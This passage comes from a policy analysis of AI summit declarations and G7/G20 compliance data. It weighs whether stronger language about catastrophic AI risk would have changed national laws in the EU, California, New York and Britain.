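The researchers first identify promises in the summit documents using the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). Under its rules, a commitment is a separate, measurable promise of future action that politically binds the leaders who make it. Coders accept "we pledge" and "we will", accept "we encourage" in some contexts, and reject "we welcome". They also leave out statements that a subject is important, such as "sustainable development is a critical concern". If G7 leaders had adopted the Bletchley sentence about catastrophic harm, coders would presumably have left it out for the same reason.

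A summit can produce hundreds of commitments, so the researchers check only a selection they consider important and representative. They checked 20 of the 148 commitments from the G7's 2025 summit.

Coders also rate the verb in each commitment. On the older test, "will", "commit" and "promise" are firm, while "support", "reaffirm" and "agree" are weak. In *Ambition-Adjusted G7 Commitments and Compliance* (2026), John Kirton, who directs the research groups, instead rates verbs by whether governments are promising to do more than before. On that test, "implement" and "dismantle" are firm, but "continue", "sustain" and "develop a roadmap" are weak. A phrase such as "we will continue" could therefore be firm on one test and weak on the other, and results from different years are not quite comparable.

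Analysts then look at what each member did between one summit and the next. They give +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure or when they can find no evidence either way. To publish the scores as percentages, they convert −1 to 0%, 0 to 50% and +1 to 100%. Because partial compliance counts as 50%, the G20's long-run average of 71% doesn't mean that governments kept 71% of their promises. Governments have fully met 54% of the G20 commitments checked and 62% of the G7 ones.

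A high score also doesn't mean that the promise caused the action. Under the manual's rules, a government can get full marks for keeping a promise by chance. It can also get full marks if it promised to ratify a treaty that it had already ratified years before the summit, as long as it doesn't withdraw. The Global Governance Program warns that nobody can assume a summit fully caused governments' actions without tracing each decision in detail.

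### Verbs, dates and money

The largest analysis of these scores, by Rapson and Kirton in *AI for Global Governance*, uses 5,994 assessments of G7 members and 7,940 of G20 members. Each assessment is one member's score on one commitment. Their regression estimates how the chance of compliance changes with a feature of the commitment or the summit, such as a firm verb, while holding the other features constant.

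In the G20 data, firmer verbs are associated with a 37% increase in compliance, naming a date with a 40% decrease, and naming a sum of money with a 55% decrease. Rapson and Kirton describe these as effects on the probability of compliance, but they are almost certainly changes in the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), which this type of regression normally produces. The 166% increase for G7 promises on social policy, for example, couldn't be a change in probability, because it would raise a probability of 62% to 165%.

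A 37% rise in the odds is a much smaller rise in probability. If governments fully meet 54% of their commitments, the odds are 0.54 divided by 0.46, or about 1.17. Multiplying by 1.37 gives 1.61, which corresponds to a probability of about 62%. A firm verb is therefore associated with a gain of about eight percentage points. The table repeats the calculation for other features. The results are illustrative because 54% is the average for all G20 commitments, including those with firm verbs.

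| Feature in the G20 data | Reported change | Chance of full compliance, starting from 54% |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers meet before the summit | +55% | About 65% |
| Firmer verb | +37% | About 62% |
| Timeframe of several years | −37% | About 43% |
| Names a date | −40% | About 41% |
| Names a sum of money | −55% | About 35% |

A meeting of ministers before the summit is associated with a larger gain in compliance than a firm verb is. A meeting afterwards also does slightly better than a firm verb, at 49%. If these associations were causal, the process would matter more than the wording. In the G7 data, Rapson and Kirton do not report firm verbs among the features that raise compliance. This makes it harder to apply the G20 result to AI, because the G7 wrote the Hiroshima code.

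On the measure that Rapson and Kirton use, all the features in their models together explain only 7.3% of the variation in G7 compliance and 8.3% in the G20. Whether a government keeps a promise therefore depends mostly on other things, such as its budget, its legislature or a change of leader.

Kirton and Rapson's earlier study, *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, found similar results for the G20. It analysed 5,407 assessments from 2008 to 2018. Compliance was about 12% higher with firm verbs and 15% lower with a specific date, and the model again explained about 7% of the variation. But the assessments cover only 277 commitments. Because every member signs the same sentence, the study compares only 277 wordings, and its results are less certain than the number of assessments suggests.

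The lower scores for dates and money do not show that vague promises work better, because a failure to deliver a set sum by a set year is much easier to see than a failure to "support" something. A country that delivers three quarters of a large aid pledge may have changed its policy far more than one that fully complies with a promise to hold talks. The pattern for dates may also be specific to the G20. In a collection of articles for the G7's 2026 summit, Pirzada, a researcher in the Toronto network, reports 76% compliance for G7 climate promises with deadlines, which is close to the G7's average for all subjects.

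Legal-sounding language doesn't clearly increase compliance either. In *Comparing G7/8, G20 and BRICS Compliance*, Bracht and Nguyen (2018) studied a smaller set of G20 commitments and found that those referring to international law had lower compliance. Commitments that referred to earlier summits had higher compliance, perhaps because leaders tend to repeat promises that are already going well.

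### Do firm verbs hold up in smaller comparisons?

Nearly all the simple averages for particular subjects and summits show higher compliance with commitments that use firm verbs, but the size of the gap varies widely. The climate figures for the G7 and for the G20 after 2015 come from Kirton, Warren and Rapson (2021), *Creating Compliance with G20 and G7 Climate Change Commitments*. The energy figures come from *G7 France: The Évian Summit*, the collection that includes Pirzada's article.

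| Commitments compared | Firm verbs | Weak verbs |
|---|---|---|
| G7 summit of 1996 (21 commitments) | 78% | 60% |
| G7 summit of 2025, halfway through the year (20) | 78% | About 70% |
| G7 climate commitments since 1985 (92) | 75% | 72% |
| G7 energy commitments | 86% | 81% |
| G20 climate commitments, 2015 to 2020 (21) | 77% | 67% |
| G20 climate commitments, 2009 to 2018 (29) | 81% | 61% |

Kirton puts 2025 compliance with weak-verb promises at 35%, but that figure halves the score of every weak promise to reflect its low ambition. The halving makes the gap between weak and strong verbs look much larger. Without it, compliance is about 70%, which is the figure used here.

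Even this smaller gap seems to depend on a single promise. At the 2025 summit, G7 leaders said they would develop a roadmap for trading critical minerals to common standards. "Develop a roadmap" is weak wording on Kirton's test, and their governments scored only 25% on the promise at the halfway point. The other seven weak promises average about 77%, almost the same as the firm ones.

The last row of the table gives the average score for the G20 climate promises listed in the coding manual. The list also allows comparisons within a single summit. In Seoul in 2010, leaders made four of these promises. The two with weak verbs scored 63% and 74%, and the two with firm verbs scored 65% and 13%. In Brisbane four years later, by contrast, all three firm promises scored higher than both weak ones. With so few promises, the content of each promise affects the scores at least as much as its verb does.

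Coders also make judgements that can affect the result. In one 2018 G20 promise, leaders "reaffirm" the Paris Agreement and "commit" to implementing it. Coders treated "reaffirm" as a preamble and counted the promise as firm, and it scored 87% for compliance. If they had classified it by its first verb, its score would have raised the average for weak promises.

### Why governments choose firm words

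The most likely explanation for the pattern is that governments choose verbs to match what they already plan to do. Officials negotiate these texts line by line. A finance ministry with money in next year's budget can accept "we will", while one that doubts it can deliver will ask for "we support" or "we will explore". Compliance would then be higher for firm promises even if the verbs had no effect. Downs and colleagues described this selection problem for treaties.

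An experiment makes this explanation more plausible. In *How The Prospect of Non-Compliance Affects Elite Preferences for International Cooperation*, David Victor and colleagues studied how policy elites with experience of such decisions react when their own government will probably break an agreement. The participants disliked making false promises even when nobody could enforce them, and those who cared more about the future seemed to mind most. If negotiators feel the same way, they will avoid firm verbs for promises they expect to break.

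The same aversion could give firm wording some effect, because a minister who dislikes breaking promises may work harder to keep a commitment that sounds like one. Kirton and Rapson similarly suggest that binding language creates a shared sense of urgency, but they caution that their results may not be causal. Both explanations predict the same correlation, so the regressions can't distinguish between them.

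Kirton and Rapson recommend strong language for high-priority commitments, and T20 Brasil, the forum of think tanks that advised the G20 during Brazil's presidency, urges leaders to write "we will" or "we shall". If urgency explains the link between strong language and compliance, this advice should help. If selection explains it, following the advice would make the texts firmer without changing policy, and firm verbs would soon stop indicating that a government is serious.

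### The scores for AI

*G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) reports that G7 members' compliance with their AI promises has averaged 92% since 2018, compared with 78% for all subjects, and concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise together. But the 92% is an average of only four promises, one of which was to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI".

Kirton's average leaves out the 2024 and 2025 G7 summits, for which the researchers have scored three more AI promises. They have also scored one AI promise that the G20 made in New Delhi in 2023.

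| Summit | What leaders promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| G7, 2018 | Promote workforce development and reskilling | 75% |
| G7, 2019 | Continue to explore ways to advance work on AI | 100% |
| G7, 2021 | Rally partners around a human-centric approach to AI | 94% |
| G7, 2023 | Have ministers set up the Hiroshima AI process | 100% |
| G20, 2023 | Promote cooperation and further discussions on governing AI | 100% |
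| G7, 2024 | Work to ensure that AI fosters inclusion and equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| G7, 2025 | Sustain investment in AI adoption by small firms | 88% |
| G7, 2025 | Adopt AI in energy systems and supply chains | 88% |

The 2024 score comes from Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*, and the 2025 scores come from van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*. Adding these three scores to Kirton's four lowers the G7 average only slightly, to about 91%. Scott, legal adviser to the G7 Research Group, gives an average of 74% for the wider group of 22 digital promises the researchers have checked. The high AI figure may therefore reflect which promises the researchers happened to check.

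Most of the promises were also easy to keep. For the one on equal opportunities at work, Rudolph and MacKellar gave full marks to any member that took at least four "strong" actions in about a year, and every member except France got them. Funding research on how AI will change jobs or teaching children about AI at school could count. A wealthy country with large education and labour ministries would probably do several such things in a year even if there had been no summit.

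The G20 promise was even easier to keep. Raina and Batra (2024), in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, gave all 20 members full marks for promoting cooperation on AI and furthering discussions about governing it. Under their guidelines, even a verbal affirmation could count towards cooperation. Their evidence for Argentina includes a seminar, a regional conference and General Assembly resolution 78/265, itself nonbinding, which every UN member adopted without a vote. The promise used "will", which coders rate as firm, but it committed governments to little more than talking.

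The Hiroshima promise was more demanding, because leaders told their ministers to set up a process for discussing generative AI by the end of 2023. The ministers did so, and the process produced the Hiroshima code that October. Members kept this precise, dated promise in full, contrary to the G20 pattern. But the leaders had asked for a discussion, and its main result was another voluntary text.

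None of the eight promises required a government to test a dangerous model or stop a company from releasing one. The scores therefore can't show whether governments would keep such a promise, however firmly worded.

### Experiments with wording

Experiments can deal with the selection problem because the researcher assigns the wording at random. The best-known experiment on international rules is Geoffrey Wallace's *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (2013). Wallace surveyed Americans about torture, told some of them about an international agreement against it, and varied how binding and precise the agreement was. Hearing about the agreement made respondents somewhat less willing to support torture.

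This is good evidence that a rule can affect opinion, but for opinion to change policy, voters would have to care enough to press their government, and the government would have to give way. Most people also have moral views on torture before they hear about any treaty. Few voters have heard of the Hiroshima code, and fewer would notice if their government ignored it.

*I'll Be There* reports an experiment closer to a summit promise. Researchers emailed people an invitation and made small changes to its wording, which affected how many people promised to attend. Making a promise seemed to raise attendance, but the estimate was too imprecise to say by how much. The participants were deciding about their own time, whereas a prime minister needs a cabinet, a budget and often a parliament to keep a summit promise.

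Neither experiment varied how alarming a danger sounded. Researchers could test this for AI quite cheaply. They could show officials the same draft commitment to test advanced models and ask how much money or staff they would assign to it. Half the officials would see a preamble about "serious harm", and the rest would see one about "catastrophic harm". Their answers would be hypothetical, but the experiment would at least test wording about the severity of harm.

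### The 1.5°C phrase

The best case that a few words can matter comes from climate policy. In the Paris Agreement of December 2015, governments set the aim of holding global warming well below 2°C and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. Small island states, some of which could become uninhabitable as the sea rises, had fought for the 1.5°C figure for years. The Agreement is a binding treaty, but its temperature goal does not require any particular country to cut emissions by a given amount, so in practice the goal works much like a nonbinding text.

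When governments adopted the Agreement, they also invited the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, to write a special report on 1.5°C, which it published in October 2018. The panel found that to stay within 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by about 2050, roughly two decades earlier than for 2°C. Within days the British government asked its climate advisers whether to change the country's target. They recommended net zero by 2050, and in June 2019 Parliament replaced the existing target of an 80% cut. New Zealand passed its own law that November and included the 1.5°C limit in the statement of purpose.

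Other causes also contributed to these targets. In 2017, a year before the report, Sweden passed a law to reach net zero by 2045. School strikes and other protests put pressure on governments in 2018 and 2019, and renewable energy was getting cheaper. A separate clause of the Paris Agreement calls for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century, so governments might have adopted net-zero targets without the 1.5°C phrase, though many would probably have picked a later year. The British target in particular would be hard to explain without the phrase, because the government asked for new advice in direct response to the report, which existed only because of the phrase.

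The 1.5°C phrase changed national laws without a firm verb. Kirton and colleagues write that world leaders agreed to keep warming under 1.5°C, but "pursuing efforts" is a much softer promise. The phrase does not describe a catastrophe either. Its strength was its number, which scientists could turn into a date and legislators could put into a law. Governments have still complied poorly, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than the pre-industrial average. A researcher who looked only at compliance would call the phrase a failure and miss its effect on national laws.

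The Bletchley summit followed a partly similar route. Governments commissioned a scientific report there, and California's legislators later used it to argue for their AI safety law. But the Declaration contained no figure for the scientists to work from. The IPCC could calculate how much carbon dioxide the world can emit before it passes 1.5°C, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate which AI models a government would have to restrict, or by when, to avoid "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

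## Would stronger wording about catastrophic risk have changed policy?

Stronger wording about catastrophic risk would probably have made little difference in the places that now have the strictest rules. The 2023 Bletchley Declaration already used the word "catastrophic", but governments said less about such harm at later summits. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk when the Bletchley and Seoul texts were new, and signed another after the Paris summit, where governments hardly mentioned the subject. A more concrete promise might have changed more, but governments would have found it harder to agree on one.

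### Describing a danger and promising to act

Suppose the same governments had met in the same forum on the same date but written a different text. In Paris in February 2025, for example, they could have written that advanced AI might kill very large numbers of people or escape human control.

That would be a stronger description of the danger. A stronger promise would be, for example, to require outside tests of the most capable models by the end of 2026. Governments can strengthen either one alone, as they did with the description at Bletchley.

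This comparison assumes that everyone would still have signed. A government might have refused the stronger text, or accepted it only if the others dropped something else. A full estimate therefore has to include the wording's effect on negotiators as well as on the people who read the final text.

### The case for a common language

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that agreed guardrails for AI would mean "we are all talking the same language" (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A legislator promoting a bill can quote a sentence that her own government has signed, and ministers then have to explain why they aren't acting on it. Opponents also find it harder to dismiss a danger as science fiction, and Recital 110 of the EU AI Act may have had this effect for loss of control.

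Burnham's remark supports stronger promises more directly than it supports stronger descriptions of the risk. His guardrails set out what developers and governments should do, and he told the MPs that he did not want "to alarm anybody".

### The case that domestic politics decides

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that governments mostly agree to treaties that require what they would have done anyway, which implies that a stronger phrase would have changed little. Britain, for example, hosted the Bletchley summit and wrote the Declaration, yet Quartz reported at the time that it had no plans for specific AI legislation. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. It won the election, but Britain still has no such law. Since the phrase and a promise to voters were not enough to produce a law in the country that wrote the Declaration,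 a stronger phrase would hardly have produced one in the other signatory countries.

Anyone who thinks stronger wording would not have changed policy has to explain why people bargain over wording. Formula companies lobbied hard over the WHO code, but the code listed practices they should stop. Calling a risk catastrophic in a declaration doesn't require anyone to stop doing anything.

### How strong words could backfire

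Strong wording can deter governments from signing. In September 2026 Burnham asked the UN General Assembly for "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that President Trump had told the same meeting a few hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". Deccan Herald, reporting on the Indian prime minister's proposal for a global compact on AI at the 2025 G20 summit, noted that the US government had rejected efforts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. Because these objections are to international rules, they suggest that a stronger promise would have lost the American signature, but they are weaker evidence that a stronger description of the risk would have done so.

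Mild wording can also put governments off signing. According to Kirton, 62 countries, the EU and the African Union accepted the Paris summit's statement in 2025, while the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked excessive regulation in his Paris speech. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. So Britain, at least, wanted the text to say more about danger.

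In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, argues instead that urgent declarations lose their force if nobody enforces them. The villagers in Aesop's fable stop responding because the boy lies about the wolf. Floridi thinks the warnings about AI have been true every time, but people have learned that no action will follow. He compares this to inflation, because each new declaration gets less attention and changes behaviour less. Companies can attend the meetings, sign the declarations and carry on much as before.

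Floridi expects officials and campaigners who follow the subject closely to become sceptical, and the general public to see a lot of activity and assume that somebody is in charge. Ministers can then answer calls for a law by saying that governance is already under way. Floridi calls this the "governance illusion" and argues that it can leave people worse off than if there were no declarations, because it weakens the pressure for real rules.

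He does not oppose all soft law. Some of it prepares the way for binding rules, as he believes earlier frameworks did for the EU's data protection law and for the AI Act. (He led one of the groups whose principles he credits with influencing the Act.) Other texts take the place of binding rules. Floridi offers four signs for telling them apart while negotiators are still drafting:

- a review mechanism or an expiry date
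- a timetable for a binding instrument
- specific responsibilities for identifiable actors
- some duty to monitor or report

He concludes that the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and Delhi texts are substitutes for law, and that only the OECD AI Principles arguably pass.

None of the four signs concerns how alarming a text is. By this test, a declaration that warned of mass deaths would score the same as one that mentioned only "risks". The G7's Hiroshima code, which Floridi does not score, would do fairly well because it addresses developers, anticipates later law and now has a reporting system.

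Floridi's evidence that credibility wears out also comes mostly from other areas, such as research on false alarms and the technology industry's 15 years of self-regulation. He does not measure whether officials took the Delhi declaration less seriously than the Bletchley one. He also accepts that the first declaration on a subject can carry considerable weight, and that narrow agreements on catastrophic risk are more feasible than general ones because even rival powers want to avoid a catastrophe. His argument therefore supports writing fewer and firmer texts, but not necessarily milder ones.

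### The G7 in 2018 and 2025

By Kirton's count, 21 of the G7 leaders' 24 commitments on AI at the 2018 Charlevoix summit dealt with risks, compared with eight, or 17%, at Kananaskis in 2025. He gives the 2025 total as both 47 and 49, but the percentage fits 47. Canada hosted both summits, and Trump and Emmanuel Macron attended both as presidents. Kirton describes the shift in emphasis from AI's risks to its rewards as deliberate.

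Lawmakers began to regulate severe AI risks even as G7 leaders emphasised risk less. In 2018 no G7 member had a law on severe risks from AI models. Within four months of the Kananaskis summit, the EU's duties on developers of the most capable models had begun to apply and California had enacted SB 53, so lawmakers evidently did not need G7 leaders to keep emphasising risk.

However, the counts are a poor measure of language about catastrophe. The 2018 commitments concern privacy, cybersecurity, retraining workers and involving women in AI, and none that Kirton lists mentions weapons, mass deaths or loss of control. AI models also became much more capable between the two summits, which gave legislators a reason to act regardless of what their leaders wrote. In the United States, federal policy and the G7's language did change together in 2025, when the administration also renamed the American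 safety institute. The administration's interest in competitiveness probably explains both changes.

### The thresholds promised in Seoul

In May 2024, ministers at the Seoul summit made an unusually concrete promise to work out, in time for the next summit, in France, the thresholds at which a risk from frontier AI becomes severe.

The Paris summit statement contains no thresholds. It commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits, notes the voluntary commitments made there, and then discusses information integrity and transparency. Governments do not appear to have agreed on common thresholds elsewhere by then. France had organised the summit around other subjects, such as public-interest AI, work and sustainability, and a new US president had taken office three weeks earlier.

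Companies made a similar promise at the same summit with the same deadline, and most published a framework in time. Both promises involved severe risk, so the description of the danger cannot explain why the governments produced nothing. The companies had an easier task, since each could choose its own thresholds, while the ministers needed agreement among 28 parties. It was also obvious which companies had failed to publish, whereas no particular minister had broken the governments' joint promise.

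California's legislators later had to choose a death threshold themselves. If the governments at Seoul had agreed on a number, the legislators could have copied or rejected it. Calling the risks "catastrophic" instead of "severe" would not have given them a number.

### Laws that followed milder texts

The summit texts said less about catastrophe after 2024. The Paris statement was about inclusive and sustainable AI. In February 2026, eighty-eight countries and international organisations adopted the New Delhi declaration, which Floridi describes as built around inclusive, human-centred development. If legislators relied on strong international language to pass binding rules on severe risk, we would expect those rules to have become rarer or weaker in this period.

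| Year | Summit text | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Bletchley: "catastrophic" harm | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act |
| 2024 | Seoul: "severe risks" | EU adopts the Act; California's governor vetoes SB 1047; South Korea passes its AI Basic Act |
| 2025 | Paris: inclusion and sustainability | EU duties on the most capable models begin; California enacts SB 53; New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
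| 2026 | New Delhi: inclusive, human-centred AI | SB 53 takes effect; the European Commission gains enforcement powers; EU negotiators agree to delay rules on high-risk systems |

California offers the closest comparison, because the same governor and state senator were involved with both bills. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 four months after the Seoul summit and signed SB 53 seven months after the Paris summit. In between, the senator narrowed the bill and the governor's own experts recommended more disclosure. Those domestic changes explain the different outcomes much better than the summit texts do, since the texts became milder between Seoul and Paris.

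Legislation takes time, so the language of 2023 might have influenced the laws of 2025. This is partly true in the EU, where negotiators copied some of that language. The explanation is less convincing for California, where the senator had published an outline of his first bill before the Bletchley summit.

The EU's retreat in 2026 doesn't match the summit language either. Inclusion was a main theme of the Paris and New Delhi summits, and their texts contained less about catastrophe. Yet EU negotiators delayed the rules on AI in areas such as employment and policing, where exclusion and discrimination are major concerns, and left the rules on systemic risk unchanged.

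Floridi writes that his argument would fail if successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely. National laws with domestic causes do not meet that condition, but they show that legislators were still willing to act after four summits in just over two years.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain is now trying to get a stronger text. It takes over the G20 presidency for 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

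The government uses strong language about the dangers of AI. Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems could build their successors without human control. He relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute. The Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026) records the Institute's belief, held with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier models and for cyber defence.

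But Burnham did not promise a law when MPs asked about a dedicated AI bill. He indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government hopes to agree the Compact in November 2027 and has no timetable for a bill, though Burnham accepted that some safeguards might have to start sooner.

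British MPs had proposed much of the same content as law before it reached the G20. Twelve days before Burnham spoke, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified gaps in British regulation, including on independent verification, mandatory incident reporting, statutory access to models and a power to stop them. Byrne, who chairs the committee, told Burnham that the guardrails echoed many of its principles. If the government waits for the Compact instead of acting on the committee's report, it will take longer for British developers to face duties to report incidents and accept outside checks.

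The Compact may not be the cause of the delay. In September, the government declined to support a ban on superintelligence that more than 70 MPs and peers had requested (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). That month, a minister answered that existing regulators would oversee most AI systems at the point of use (UK Parliament, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). In October, Breese reported that the government was struggling to agree how far any rules should go (2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Ministers might well have had no bill in 2027 even without the Compact. If so, the Compact only gives them a more respectable reason to wait, which is close to what Floridi means by the governance illusion.

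The wait could also be long. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States can block a text it dislikes. In September 2026, under the American presidency, the G20 issued a different compact, reproduced in the G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026). That text opens with productivity, competitiveness and economic growth. Britain has about a year to persuade the same governments to agree on human control. Burnham may be choosing his words with this in mind, since he told MPs that "guardrails" was Trump's own phrase. If Britain softens its Compact to win American support, the text it waited for will give its own legislators little to use.

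### When would stronger wording have mattered?

Stronger wording would have been most likely to change policy where legislators were already writing a rule and opponents called the danger speculative. EU negotiators were in that position in December 2023. If the Bletchley Declaration had described loss of control more plainly, and negotiators had copied that sentence into an article of the AI Act, developers would have had less room to dispute whether they must assess that risk. Even then, the wording would have affected only one category of risk, and the duties would have existed without it.

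Strong language about catastrophe in a UN text could also reach national policy through smaller governments. A ministry with a few AI specialists may copy an international text because it has nothing else to work from, as some African governments seem to have done with the African Union's strategy. However, few of these countries have companies that develop frontier models.

A stronger promise could have had a wider effect if it had named who must act, by when, and who would check. The link between firm verbs and compliance in the G20 data is too weak to show that "we will" would have been enough. Common thresholds from Seoul would have been the most useful addition, because legislators could have copied them and testing institutes could have measured models against them. Governments failed to agree on any, so the obstacle was disagreement over substance, and a bolder draft might just have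 lost signatures.

The main duties in the EU, California and New York have well-documented domestic histories, so we can be fairly confident that a more alarming adjective would not have changed them. We can be less confident about safety institutes, whose founders left fewer records of their reasons, and less confident still about countries that have only begun to write AI policy. Nobody has observed the same summit with two different texts. The comparisons here involve a handful of governments over a few years in which AI changed enormously, so they could easily miss a small effect, such as a phrase that helped one official win a budget argument.
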